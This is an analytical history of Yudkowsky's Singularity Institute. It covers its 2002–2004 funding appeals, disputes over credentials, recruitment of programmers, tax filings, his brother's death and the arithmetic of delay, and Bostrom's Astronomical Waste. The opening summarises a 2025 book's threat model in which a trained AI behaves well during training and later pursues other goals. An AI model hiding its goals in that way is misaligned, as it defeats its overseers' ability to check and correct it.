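In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so engineers neither choose a system's goals directly nor know how to check them. A system could behave well during training but pursue different goals once it became far more capable than people, and in their view humanity would not get a second attempt. They therefore call for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, with monitoring of large concentrations of AI chips.

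The book's argument still depends on both of the claims Yudkowsky had accepted by 2008. A very intelligent machine can have terrible goals, but the near-certainty in the book's title depends on the second claim, that present methods will almost always produce such goals. Many AI researchers who take the danger seriously reject that claim.

The book reverses the policy of *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky had marked relinquishment with a minus sign. It also offers an answer to Legg, since a rule that bound everyone would remove the disadvantage of being careful. The Institute had already moved in this direction in January 2024, when it published a strategy update that linked to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time.

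In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that a small team would save the world by finishing its program first, but he now wants governments to stop every such team. He and Soares still think that one project could determine what happens to everyone, so they want the halt to cover every country.

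## Appeals for money, volunteers and programmers, 2002–2004

Until November 2002 the Singularity Institute depended on Brian and Sabine Atkins to pay for Yudkowsky's work. When they had to stop, the Institute asked other believers in the Singularity for money, spare time and programming talent. Three public appeals over the next two years and the Institute's tax filings give a rough measure of the response. One or two supporters gave thousands of dollars, a few more gave a little each month, and several offered advice.

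### The fellowship loses its sponsors

Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that because of "a long series of personal financial issues", he and Sabine could no longer support the Institute. Both stayed on its board, and he stressed that they still thought it well worth helping. The Institute kept the donations in its main fund, but Yudkowsky's research fellowship no longer had a sponsor.

On 7 November Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation), explained how much money he needed. The fellowship had paid him $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on their property. He guessed that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year. He could survive on $24,000, but would probably have to give up conferences. An earlier donor had paid for four more months, which covered him until the end of February.

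In his 1999 Plan, Yudkowsky associated seed AI research with budgets of $100 million or more, but three years later the Institute could not be sure of paying one person a modest salary.

If no sponsor appeared, he intended to work full time on the Singularity until his savings ran dangerously low, and then look for a job, preferably one that left him enough mental energy to continue some of the work. He said he would consider taking a job a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time. His willingness to spend his savings is better evidence of commitment than anything he wrote about the stakes, because it would cost him something whether or not anyone else helped.

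Yudkowsky had little hope of getting money from large foundations. He thought most of them had interests too narrow for his project, took many months to decide, and relied on committees whose members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He wanted to hear about small foundations whose founders could decide quickly, but only from readers who had checked the grant criteria. He did not want to be told that it would be nice if Bill Gates helped. He thought individuals were the most likely source of money, and he encouraged readers who knew a suitable person to approach that person themselves.

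So he was asking list members for introductions as much as for their own money. He wrote little about why they should help, and didn't need to, because most Extropians had been reading his arguments for years. Near the end he asked them to consider the Institute, humanity's acceleration towards the Singularity and the question of Friendly AI, and to decide whether they wanted to see more progress. He gave no estimate of the lives at stake and didn't suggest that anyone who refused would be to blame.

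He also decided that the Institute would pay him only from donations marked for his fellowship, because he was both a director and the recipient. The restriction was not legally required, and it made his salary harder to raise.

### The advice to get a degree

Hal Finney replied the same day. He advised Yudkowsky, as he apparently had before, to go to university and get a degree, which he said would make Yudkowsky more credible and eventually make it easier to raise money. Finney thought it sad that credentials often counted for more than the quality of someone's ideas, but he pointed out that Drexler had needed a doctorate too.

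Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, answered that Drexler was one of his main reasons for not getting one. Drexler had followed all the rules, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell it had not helped him at all. The people who mocked nanotechnology without doing any calculations had kept mocking it. Yudkowsky thought scientists will accept an unwelcome theory once experiments support it, but mostly defer to status until then. He thought AI researchers were worse about this than physicists and chemists because they had almost no experimental evidence to argue about. He believed only a working AI would convince them, and if he had one he would not need to convince them.

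This reasonably explained why a whole field is hard to win over, but Finney had been talking about money. A donor who could not judge a theory of AI might still take its author's degree as a sign that other people had examined him. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who read his paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" would either understand it or not, and that his qualifications made no difference either way. That could be true of a colleague who wanted to build the AI, but it was much less likely to be true of someone deciding whether to pay Yudkowsky's rent.

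They also disagreed about how much time was left. Finney said he had never found Yudkowsky's goal of a Singularity in 2008 credible. Yudkowsky thought a doctorate would take four or eight years, so he would have finished in 2006 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2010. That was most or all of the time available to someone who expected the Singularity in 2008, but a small part of a career for someone who expected it around 2035, the date given in the Extropian FAQ.

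Yudkowsky raised 2008 only as a possibility. He asked what would happen if it became clear that year that enormous computing power would be available in 2010, and the world needed a complete theory of Friendly AI at once. "Can I have those six years back?" The argument requires only a small chance of an early Singularity, because the loss would be so great. But the loss would be just as great if the project failed because nobody would fund a researcher without qualifications. Choosing between the two risks therefore required an estimate of how likely each was, which Yudkowsky did not give.

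Anders Sandberg was more worried about Yudkowsky's isolation than about his credentials. He doubted that Yudkowsky's writing was clear enough for readers to grasp or reject the whole theory at first reading, since even Einstein's papers were not that clear. A reader who misunderstood one term might simply give up. Sandberg feared that Yudkowsky would end up like Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, who had worked for many years on his own project outside academic research. Yudkowsky might work alone for decades and then read in the newspaper that a well-funded research group had developed the same idea. Sandberg thought that anyone who cared more about results than about credit should join a community whose members criticised and extended each other's work.

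Yudkowsky replied that this prospect did not frighten him, and that historians were welcome to leave him out. He worried about failing to build an AI, and about somebody else building an unfriendly one first. He had spent months on "Levels of Organization" because he felt he owed scientists something for all he had learned from them. He might write another paper if it seemed the best use of a couple of months, but he refused to spend his life trying to win an argument on "a battleground that's about to become obsolete".

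This answers the part of Sandberg's warning about reputation. Sandberg had also said that other researchers would find mistakes. Yudkowsky replied only that this was a nice ideal he did not see happening in practice. He had already accepted that a mistake could be fatal, so he had more reason than most researchers to want critics.

A member called Rafal agreed with Yudkowsky that a doctorate would not help but proposed other ways to reassure donors. Yudkowsky could publish a research plan detailing the first steps, with specific goals for the period he wanted funded and a rough timetable. Since he was not trying to make money, he could also put all his code online as he wrote it and post weekly summaries for non-technical readers. Rafal added that a small program enthusiasts could download and play with would count as evidence. John Grigg was so impressed that he reposted the advice and wondered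 whether it might prove a pivotal moment in Yudkowsky's life.

Rafal's proposal would have given supporters something to judge besides the argument. But Yudkowsky had no AI code to show, and the Institute had already abandoned its plan to develop the AI in public. The decision to complete a theory of Friendliness before programming made Rafal's advice even harder to follow, because it postponed any working program indefinitely. From then on, donors had to pay for theory that few of them could check.

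### The bulletin of May 2004

The Institute was still looking for the same salary a year and a half later. Its first bulletin, which Emerson sent to SL4 on 18 May 2004, listed the support the Institute had received in March and April.

| Kind of support | What the bulletin recorded |
|---|---|
| Major contributions | $7,000 and $1,200 |
| One-time contributions | Two of $200 |
| Monthly pledges | $150, $100 and three of $10 |
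| Volunteers thanked by name | Nine |
| Confirmed members of the programming team | Two, including Yudkowsky |

If every monthly donor paid in both months, the Institute received $9,160, about three-quarters of it from one person. The other donors gave $2,160, a rate of about $13,000 a year, or roughly half of Yudkowsky's old fellowship, not counting the free housing. Monthly pledges totaled $280, or $3,360 a year.

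None of the eight donors named in the bulletin appears among its nine volunteers, so members seem to have given either money or time, but rarely both. Even counting one anonymous donor as a separate person, only eighteen people had helped in either way, while the Extropians list alone had 328 subscribers in 2000. Some people who helped may have gone unmentioned, and some of the eighteen may never have belonged to either list, but most of the people who read about the Singularity every day were clearly not contributing.

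One volunteer had made progress every week for eight weeks, and Emerson wrote that the Institute felt blessed to have him. Another, Michael Anissimov, had volunteered for two years before the Institute made him its advocacy director in April. Volunteers met in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan their work.

Much of that work was publicity. The film *I, Robot* was due in July, and the Institute was preparing a website called 3 Laws Unsafe to argue that Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics would not make an AI moral. Emerson called the project urgent because of the release date and asked for designers, writers and people who could get the site to rank high in search results. Ordinary members could do this work, though very few of them could help with the theory of Friendliness, however strongly they felt about it.

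Emerson announced a two-stage "Challenge Grant Challenge", with all the money going towards a "subsistence salary" so that Yudkowsky could continue his work on Friendly AI. Major donors would first promise up to $10,000, then match what other people gave over 90 days, so the appeal could raise at most $20,000. One of the monthly donors had promised the first $2,000. Even the maximum would be less than the $24,000 that Yudkowsky had described as enough to survive on.

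With matching, a $50 gift appears to bring the Institute $100, but it adds only $50 if the major donor would have given the other $50 anyway. The Institute continued to use matched appeals for years, with much larger sums.

### How the Institute asked

Emerson's request was more direct than Yudkowsky's in 2002. He thanked the donors for taking the "very crucial step" of giving money and asked "that each in-principle supporter become a regular donor", whether they gave $10 or $1,000.

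The phrase "in-principle supporter" implied that people who agreed with the Institute but gave it nothing had already accepted a reason to give. But someone could believe that the Singularity would decide humanity's future and still doubt that the Institute would affect the outcome. Under Yudkowsky's "navigation" method, the value of a gift depended on whether it would, and Emerson assumed in the request that it would.

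He also printed the donors' names beside the amounts they had given, with major contributions at the top. Many charities publish such lists to thank supporters and show where their money comes from, but the mailing list's regular members knew each other, so they could also see who had not given. The pressure was mild, because the Institute let one donor stay anonymous and thanked people who gave $10 a month. A student listed for $10 might have felt more encouraged than reproached.

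Emerson closed by arguing that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so a safe Singularity would make Alzheimer's disease, AIDS and every other humanitarian problem easier to solve. Because the Institute pursued nothing else, Emerson wrote, it offered "the rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". This implied that donors to hospitals or famine relief were being less rational, a pointed suggestion to readers who took pride in their reasoning. The argument supports that conclusion only if a gift to the Institute made a safe Singularity noticeably more likely, and the bulletin contained little evidence of this beyond a report of "strong progress" on the theory.

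The bulletin included an endorsement from Sandberg, who had warned Yudkowsky about isolation. He called the Institute's research a bold attempt to explore the limits of intelligence, and the Institute one of the few organisations studying how to design motivation systems that produced the desired behaviour. He evidently considered the problem important and the Institute worth encouraging, despite his criticism of how its main researcher worked.

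None of the appeals asked for a fixed share of anyone's income or told people to give until it hurt. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier view that altruists did not need to prove themselves through sacrifice. The Institute expected more of anyone who wanted to help write the AI.

### So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer

The bulletin called the search for developers a top priority. Emerson wanted "Singularitarians" with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Yudkowsky reserved the word "Singularitarian" for activists, so technical skill alone would not qualify a person. People who were good enough might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time. They could read "So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer", which Yudkowsky had written for SL4's wiki, to find out whether they were good enough.

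Yudkowsky set a very high standard for programmers, warning candidates that even the best on the planet might not be good enough. He was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but joked that he would not hold anyone's reckless youth against them. He said he might have a limited number of places for programmers who were not geniuses. Everyone else who wanted to help could donate.

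This ranked believers, with the few who might design the AI first, then the programmers who could assist them, then donors. The ranking suited an organisation that was short of money, since it could still ask nearly every reader who didn't qualify as a programmer for a donation. But the ranking also followed from Yudkowsky's new caution. A mediocre team that got an AI's goals wrong would be worse than no team, so the project could not use every willing helper the way a food charity can.

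Yudkowsky's page described the required ability without giving readers a good way to measure it in themselves. As an unintended result, modest people were more likely than overconfident ones to rule themselves out. The Institute's staff later concluded that several brilliant and capable people had never contacted them because they were unsure they were good enough. One reader said the tone suggested that "only the cool kids can play with us". Another misremembered the page as saying that people without an impossibly high IQ should do nothing except send money.

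Yudkowsky explained years later that he had been describing the final programming team, and that the Institute could use other people in other jobs. He agreed that the page needed updating but kept the same standard for that team. When someone suggested recruiting from companies such as Google, Intel and IBM, he replied that they were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and other exceptional people, in as small and varied a group as he could assemble.

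His timetable had also been wrong. Several readers were amused that he had expected to use Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. He answered that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly tested language other than C++, and had thought Java would be the best choice when coding began "in a few years". By the time he answered, he found that expectation funny too. There was no job on the project for someone who had trained for it in 2004.

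Some skilled people did offer to help. One was Norm Wilson, who had founded a small software company that specialised in parsing. He had once clicked on a Yahoo directory link labelled "What is the meaning of life?" He did not find what he expected, but he followed SL4 for several years without posting. Wilson (2003) introduced himself to the list in *JOIN* in May 2003. He had just read "Levels of Organization", which impressed him so much that he wanted to contribute directly in his own field.

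Wilson's message partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that he needed to reach only a few readers who understood the theory. It is also evidence for Sandberg's view that papers could bring useful people into the work. Wilson had known about the Singularity for years while keeping only "a passive eye" on it. He had presumably already heard how much was supposed to be at stake, but he offered to help because a technical paper touched on something he knew how to do.

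By September 2005, would-be programmers had a separate mailing list called "seedaiwannabees". One of them argued there that a single "mad genius" would probably design the first general AI. This person might need a team to carry out instructions and build the less important parts, the programmer thought, but would find the central design too hard to explain to anyone else. In *Fwd*, corwin (2005) brought the argument to SL4 because he disagreed with it. He could not think of anyone who had both invented a new theory and completed the design of something so complicated.

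Corwin's main example was Google. Its two founders had a simple and original idea, but other people designed the computer clusters, file system and processing software that made the company fast, and those systems influenced its growth in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin also thought that people working alone were too likely to make conceptual mistakes or get stuck in their own theories. He believed that developing AI would take a culture of people doing important work together, although that culture might fit inside one company.

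This dispute mattered to potential donors. If one exceptional person could design the AI, paying that person a subsistence salary could be the best use of charitable money, and most other believers could do little except contribute to it. If corwin was right, the same money would achieve much less until the Institute had recruited several strong researchers and connected them with others. The later history of AI supports corwin's view, since large teams at well-funded companies built the leading systems using discoveries and tools from thousands of people elsewhere.

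### "Donate Today and Tomorrow"

In October 2004, an appeal on SL4 had the subject line "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". As in 2002, members responded by discussing whether Yudkowsky could get support from universities. Robin Lee Powell wrote that Yudkowsky had no doctorate, which "pretty much rules out this avenue". On 22 October, Jeff Medina (2004) disagreed on several grounds in *SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*.

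He wrote that many respected journals hide authors' names from reviewers, so a missing degree would make no difference. Even at the others, nobody would reject a good paper for that reason alone. Universities also cared more about good research than about any particular qualification. The physicist Freeman Dyson, for example, had been a professor at Cornell and Princeton without a doctorate. If the lack of one became a problem, Yudkowsky could get one, and he might be better off as a student than he was at the Institute, because doctoral students receive money to live on and support for their research. Outside the United States he could avoid two years of classes, and a few universities, including the University of Technology in Sydney, would award a doctorate for work that a candidate had already published.

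Medina's argument was better than Finney's. Yudkowsky had treated a doctorate as years taken away from Friendly AI, but Medina pointed out that a university might pay him to work on it during those years. If so, he could earn credentials while working on the Singularity, and the Institute could spend its donations on somebody else.

Medina probably made it sound too easy. Yudkowsky had not attended high school, and universities usually expect an undergraduate degree for admission to a doctorate. He would have needed a supervisor willing to take on Friendly AI when hardly any academics worked on it. Dyson had studied at Cambridge and made his name by solving an important problem in physics. A doctorate awarded for earlier publications would have required enough of them, and Yudkowsky had been reluctant to spend time writing papers. Still, the organisation could barely pay one salary, so it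 had good reason to investigate.

The following month Yudkowsky became a donor himself, when he gave money to the Institute in memory of a member of his family.

### The tax filings and the donors who came later

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor published *SIAI—An Examination*, an analysis of the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the Institute's reported grants for 2002, 2003 and 2004 all went to Yudkowsky for work on AI. He was paid in the same way in 2005. According to the filings, no public funds went towards these grants because he was also an officer, which is consistent with the rule he had described in his appeal.

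At the end of 2004 the Institute had about $32,450, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said it would cost to support him for one year. The Institute therefore could not have hired the team it was advertising for, even if the right people had applied.

The Institute's finances improved in 2005, but an apparent mistake in the accounts makes it unclear by how much. The 2005 figures imply a year-end balance of $165,284, but the Institute reported only $95,105 at the start of 2006. The difference is close to the $72,000 it had estimated for its programmes in 2005, and according to the analysis, someone may have left part of that spending out of the calculation. If the lower figure is correct, the Institute's funds roughly tripled during the year.

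Donations grew much faster from 2006, mainly because of a few wealthy people. In 2007 the investor Peter Thiel gave $125,000, and two other donors gave $123,000 and $75,000. Together the three gave about ten times what the Institute had held at the end of 2004. The contributor had expected a broad base of small donations and admitted being badly wrong. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reliance on the rich in his Plan.

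Dollar totals are a poor measure of how committed each person was, because the bulletin and the filings record what people gave but not how much they had left. A gift of $125,000 might not change how an investor lived, while $10 a month could matter to a student.

Some later donors did say what they had left. In the winter of 2010–2011, the person who had given $7,000 in 2004 joined Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, in offering to match donations of up to $125,000. During that campaign, a reader asked a donor who had given an entire bank account how they would cope with an unexpected emergency, and whether it was rational in general for people to give the Institute all their savings. The next summer, in the discussion of *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, someone gave $5,100, "the current balance of my bank account", and promised to find more before the campaign ended.

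Nobody in these exchanges appears to have asked for that much. Some supporters urged restraint, and one commenter on the summer campaign warned that the people who endured the most hardship would not necessarily contribute the most. A donor who kept enough money for a few comforts, the commenter argued, might recover better from work, start a company and eventually give far more. This argument rests on the same stakes and the same duty to do as much as possible, but it supports giving less at first.

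The contributor who examined the tax filings had also become convinced, and decided after finishing the analysis to give more than originally planned. The contributor had not yet settled on a sum, but it had to be one that "won't cause wife aggro".

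## A death in November 2004 and the arithmetic of delay

Yudkowsky's younger brother, Yehuda Nattan Yudkowsky, died on 1 November 2004 at the age of nineteen. Nobody identified his body for three days, so the family did not learn of his death until 4 November. Yudkowsky spent a week and a half with them in Chicago. On 18 November, back in Atlanta, he announced the death on three transhumanist mailing lists, including SL4.

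Yudkowsky (2004) later published the message on his website with a collection of the replies. In it he described his brother's death as one of about 150,000 that day, and converted between deaths and hours at that rate. Members of the lists had used the same figure for years to argue that each day of delay in reaching the Singularity meant more deaths.

### What he asked of his readers

Yudkowsky used to say that he had four living grandparents and intended to keep them until the last star in the galaxy burned out. He still had all four, but he did not think he would say it any more, because the Singularity would come too late for his brother Yehuda. He had never thought of Yehuda as one of the people he needed to protect.

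Yudkowsky's family was religious, and he did not think the customary words had comforted his parents. He wrote that Yehuda no longer existed anywhere and that this made him angry, and he did not want his readers to soften it.

Yudkowsky asked readers who had been putting off a talk with relatives about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, to have it now. The delay in identifying Yehuda had made cryonics impossible for him. Yudkowsky also suggested that readers follow the Jewish custom of giving to charity on behalf of the dead. He gave $1,800 to the Singularity Institute, nearly a month's income at the rate his fellowship had paid in 2002. For people who objected to the Institute, he suggested the Methuselah Foundation, through which Aubrey de Grey hoped to defeat ageing by medical means. Readers could therefore do what he asked without sharing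 his views about AI.

When Michael Wilson heard the news, he said, "We shall have to work faster." Yudkowsky welcomed only condolences like this.

In May 2005 he added an account of a visit to the grave, in which he expected more of other people. He thought hospitals should routinely freeze unidentified patients. He had talked to his family about cryonics, and he described their refusal as choosing suicide. He recalled Chiune Sugihara, the Japanese consul in Lithuania who saved thousands of Jews by issuing visas against orders, and asked why so many decent people had kept silent under the Nazis. He thought resisting death took less sacrifice than resisting the Nazis, yet fewer people did it.

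Sugihara knew that a visa could get a family out of the country, but nobody knew whether a frozen patient could ever be revived or whether a donation to the Institute would save anyone. Someone who declined to sign up for cryonics or to donate might have cared about death as much as Yudkowsky did and doubted that the remedy worked, yet the comparison makes their inaction look like complicity.

### The replies

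Yudkowsky published 32 letters, some of which he shortened, and several donation notes. He had said in advance what he did not want to hear, so people who disagreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. The collection is therefore better evidence of how sympathetic members thought about death than of how many people his message persuaded.

Most of the writers said they were sorry anyway. Thirteen mentioned people they themselves had lost. Gina Miller's sister had died at nineteen, and her husband was having chemotherapy as she wrote. Samantha Atkins, who had criticised Yudkowsky's plans for a Sysop, remembered relatives telling her at fourteen that her cousin had died because it was God's will or because the family had not prayed with enough faith. Harvey Newstrom wrote that nothing anyone said could lessen the loss.

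Many of the letters called for renewed effort. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick repeated Wilson's words, and Nader Chehab wrote that "sooner is better". Marc Geddes, noticing his own first signs of ageing, had recently urged Yudkowsky to hurry. He now asked everyone to donate, and named three AI projects, including Yudkowsky's, as the only serious ones. But several writers meant Yudkowsky's effort. Robert Aikin told him to finish what he had started. Thomas Buckner saw the community's work as the only hopeful prospect and called himself "only a kibitzer", an onlooker who gives advice.

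Kwame Porter-Robinson offered condolences and then disagreed with Wilson, writing that "we shall have to work smarter". He did not explain, but the difference between working faster and working smarter is important for a project that could kill everyone if it went wrong, because working smarter might include noticing that the project needs more time.

Other writers shared the anger but supported different causes. Michael Dickey wanted science to bring back people who were already dead, an idea he took from the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov. He said that some members worked on AI and others on ageing, and that he would devote himself to reviving the dead. Gregory Yob, who wrote as Hara Ra, was appalled that so few Extropians had signed up for cryonics. Bill Hibbard, whose brother had died of cancer in 1997, wanted more medical research and recommended exercise and giving up tobacco. Kip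 Werking was willing to support either Yudkowsky or de Grey, and warned against both false hope and apathy.

Two of the letters describe how belief turned into commitment. Giulio Prisco had long been a transhumanist but had only read the lists. After his mother died, about three years earlier, he felt that something needed doing at once and became active. Michael Roy Ames thought that few people could stay enthusiastic through rational thinking alone, so he regularly did things that made him look closely at disease and death to avoid becoming complacent. Prisco had held the same beliefs for years before he acted on them, and neither man had learned anything new about how many people were dying.

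Anger at death did not depend on expecting a Singularity either. Danielle Egan offered her condolences "in the form of anger" and asked Yudkowsky to note that she was not a transhumanist. Peter, a religious man, had been present at 122 deaths through his work with the dying. When his first wife died at 23, his grandfather told him to ask what her death would enable him to do for the world, and he had tried to live by that advice for 45 years.

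The published notes record $2,052 in gifts from five people, about a month of Yudkowsky's old salary. Mike Li, who felt too awkward to say much, made his first donation to the Institute, giving $699 because that was the balance in his PayPal account. Christopher Healey gave $103 in November and $1,000 in January. He dedicated the second gift to Yehuda "and the other 11,699,999 who have died since". He had evidently multiplied 150,000 deaths a day by 78, the number of days from 1 November to 17 January, counting both dates.

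### An hour of work and an hour of deaths

Yudkowsky had told his readers to "convert the units", and gave several examples. At 150,000 deaths a day, they work out as follows.

| Time | Deaths in that time | What Yudkowsky compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | About 104 | Everyone the cryonics organisations had frozen so far |
| Half an hour | 3,125 | The attack on the World Trade Center |
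| About three hours | 20,000 | The time he spent writing the message |
| One year | 55 million | – |

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the rate is about 1.7 deaths a second, slightly less than the 1.8 he gave. That is 6,250 deaths an hour, and 20,000 divided by 6,250 is 3.2.

These figures describe how many people die while something else is happening. Yudkowsky went further when he wrote that the essay "took twenty thousand lives to write". Those people would have died whether he wrote it or not, unless the hours he spent on it delayed the Singularity. An hour of one person's work is worth an hour of the world's deaths only if three things are true.

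The arithmetic of delay holds only if the Singularity ends death for nearly everyone soon after it arrives and nothing else is about to do the same. If de Grey's approach succeeded first, most of the deaths would already have stopped, and an earlier Singularity would save far fewer people.

The calculation also assumes that work brings the Singularity closer, and an extra hour from one person brings it a full hour closer only if everything else is waiting for that person. If a hundred people have equal shares of the remaining work, an extra hour from one of them brings the end forward by 36 seconds, or about 62 deaths. For someone who works alone, the calculation gives too low a figure. At 40 hours a week, that person needs all 168 hours of the week to get through 40 hours of work, so each extra hour of work ends the project 4.2 hours earlier, and an hour of rest would appear to cause 26,000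 deaths. Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to give up resting, and his 1999 Plan had argued against overwork, but the calculation sets no limit on how much a person should work.

Finally, hurrying must not make a disaster more likely. If *p* is the chance that the Singularity ends death, *h* is the number of hours by which the work brings it forward, and *x* is the extra chance of human extinction that comes from hurrying, the average number of lives saved in a world of six billion people is roughly:

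6,250 × *p* × *h* − 6,000,000,000 × *x*

Even if the Singularity were certain to end death, the gain from bringing it forward by one hour would disappear if hurrying added about a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. No one could measure a risk that small for a machine that nobody had designed, so no one could tell from the death rate alone whether saving the hour would do good or harm.

Yudkowsky had accepted by then that haste could be fatal, but working faster on the theory of Friendly AI could still save time without reducing safety. His grief does not seem to have revived his old confidence that superintelligences were bound to be benevolent, since he told SL4 on 29 December 2004 that this belief had been a mistake. But in the November message he mentioned only in passing that humanity might not survive the Singularity, so a reader who knew nothing else about his work could easily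 have concluded that only speed mattered.

### Earlier uses of the figure

Yudkowsky had been citing the figure of 150,000 deaths a day since at least December 1998, but at first he gave it little weight. That month Bostrom asked the Extropians to suppose that delaying the Singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it, and said he was fairly sure that they should then wait. Yudkowsky wondered whether Bostrom really meant that they should push harder, given how many people died each day. He himself did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within about a thousand years. The universe had already lasted fifteen billion years, he wrote, and "the tradeoff between time and probability is all in favor of probability". He suspected that urgency was a "human perversion". He was in a "tearing hurry" because he feared that humanity would destroy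 itself first, though he would also have liked his grandparents to live.

Bostrom agreed that the daily deaths counted, but wanted to compare them with everyone who had ever died or might yet live. When Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or turn, Bostrom (1998) proposed climbing aboard while it was still moving slowly and getting into the driver's seat. He added that people should favour human survival because they wanted to live, even if doing so were slightly immoral, and that Yudkowsky was asking them to engineer their own "martyrdom".

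In January 2001 Yudkowsky listed the views he said he had held since the first day he heard the word "Singularity". One was that ending the 150,000 daily deaths was among the main moral reasons for it. This seems to conflict with what he had told Bostrom. A person can want to end death and still think the odds of success matter more than the date, but anyone who treats next year and the year 2900 as equally good is not counting the 55 million deaths in each year of delay. Deaths during the delay seem to have become more important to him between 1998 and 2001, and he then remembered having had this concern from the start.

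Yudkowsky also knew that statistics do little for someone in mourning. When Alexander Chislenko died in May 2000, Yudkowsky hoped the death would "remind us of what we fight for" and gave no figures. In December 2001, after two Extropians wrote about losing a parent, he replied that his four grandparents were alive and that he meant to keep them alive. He explained that he could encourage people better by mentioning his own family than by "citing statistics", though he also gave the figure of 150,000. More, who had lost his father at eleven, told one of the bereaved members that conquering death would be "the core extropian concern" until people achieved it. He planned to open a separate list about longevity that afternoon.

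Members could be very confident about their own survival. That July, Yudkowsky had told those under forty that, barring a truck or an early heart attack, they had "essentially" a "cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age, but the member he was answering did not believe it.

### Counting other people's deaths

The same reasoning could make a political opponent responsible for deaths. After Bill Joy called in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies, the Extropy Institute announced a response that referred to "complicity in the face of entropy and death". More argued in that response, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, that six billion people would never all agree to Joy's plan, and that many of them desperately needed the medical and material benefits he wanted to withhold. The first argument is about whether a ban could work, so it holds even for someone who accepts Joy's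 fears. The second assumes that the benefits would outweigh the dangers, which Joy doubted.

In June 2001 the Extropians discussed saying that people who suppressed technology would have the "blood of billions" on their hands. One member objected in *Suppressing technologies can kill people* that the phrase would work better against transhumanists than for them. The member argued that most people saw new technology as both a possible benefit and a possible risk, and saw suppression as leaving things as they were, so suppression would sound dangerous only to people who were already Extropians. The member preferred the milder wording of the title, and thought a speaker for the Singularity Institute could build up to the stronger phrase by first explaining that the Institute was trying to save the world and that Joy wanted to shut it down.

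That objection was about persuasion, but it also exposes a weakness in the accusation. A speaker who blames opponents for deaths that a technology might have prevented also has to accept blame for deaths that it might cause, and superintelligence could kill everyone.

Two members had weighed the risk more personally in October 2000, under the subject line *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*. One found the Singularity frightening and would probably have lobbied for a delay if a safe one had been possible. The other, who expected to live about sixty more years, wrote of the prospect, "Dunno, sounds good to me." He reasoned that if the Singularity turned out badly he could die only once, perhaps early and perhaps unpleasantly but briefly, and that if it turned out well he might never die.

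This is a reasonable way to think about a risky treatment for oneself. A member could consent only for himself, but the Singularity would determine the outcome for everybody at once, including small children with eighty years ahead of them and people who did not want to live for ever.

The argument continued after the lists had ended. A forum essay, *Why safety is not safe*, cited more than fifty million deaths a year to argue for the fastest possible progress in technology generally. It suggested that people find even imaginary dangers of progress vivid but hardly notice the dangers of going without it. That may be a real bias, but correcting for it still requires estimating how large the dangers are.

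### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, published the year before Yehuda's death, Bostrom (2003) defined the loss from delay much more broadly than Yudkowsky, who counted people who die. Bostrom counted the people who could have lived if humanity had already settled the surrounding region of space, where the stars' energy was going unused.

His main estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

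1. It contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the resources around one star could run a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds.
4. All the stars together could support 10³⁸ minds. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom gave as about 10²⁹ a second.

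For readers who doubted that a computer could run a mind, he repeated the calculation with ten billion ordinary humans around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second, which makes 1.7 deaths a second negligible by comparison.

Bostrom concluded that this kind of argument favors safety over speed, though he acknowledged that it seems to call for the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could plausibly bring the settlement of space forward by only years or decades. If humanity dies out first, the whole future is lost. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reasoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. For a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible, he made reducing that risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

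The exact number of stars or minds hardly affects this result, because it applies to both sides of the comparison. The result depends on the claim that people who do not yet exist, and never will if humanity dies out, count as much as people alive today. Many people reject that claim because they see no loss comparable to a death when someone is never born.

Bostrom took up their view in the last part of the paper. If nobody now alive would live to see the settlement of space, each of six billion people would lose about 40 years of life to sudden extinction. He considered that a huge disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy the benefits, they would have vastly more to lose from extinction, and also from dying of old age while they waited. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent, and mentioned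 a Singularity as one way it could happen. Someone who cared only about existing people would then have to balance safety against speed.

The acceptable delay depends heavily on whether future people count. By Yudkowsky's figures, six billion people were alive and 150,000 died each day. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save 60 million of them on average, as many as died in 400 days. If only present people count, and each death is an equal loss, that reduction justifies a delay of up to about thirteen months. If all possible future people count too, it justifies a delay of more than ten million years. Neither answer supports going ahead regardless of risk, but the first gives a good reason not to wait very long.

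### Bostrom returns to the question in 2026

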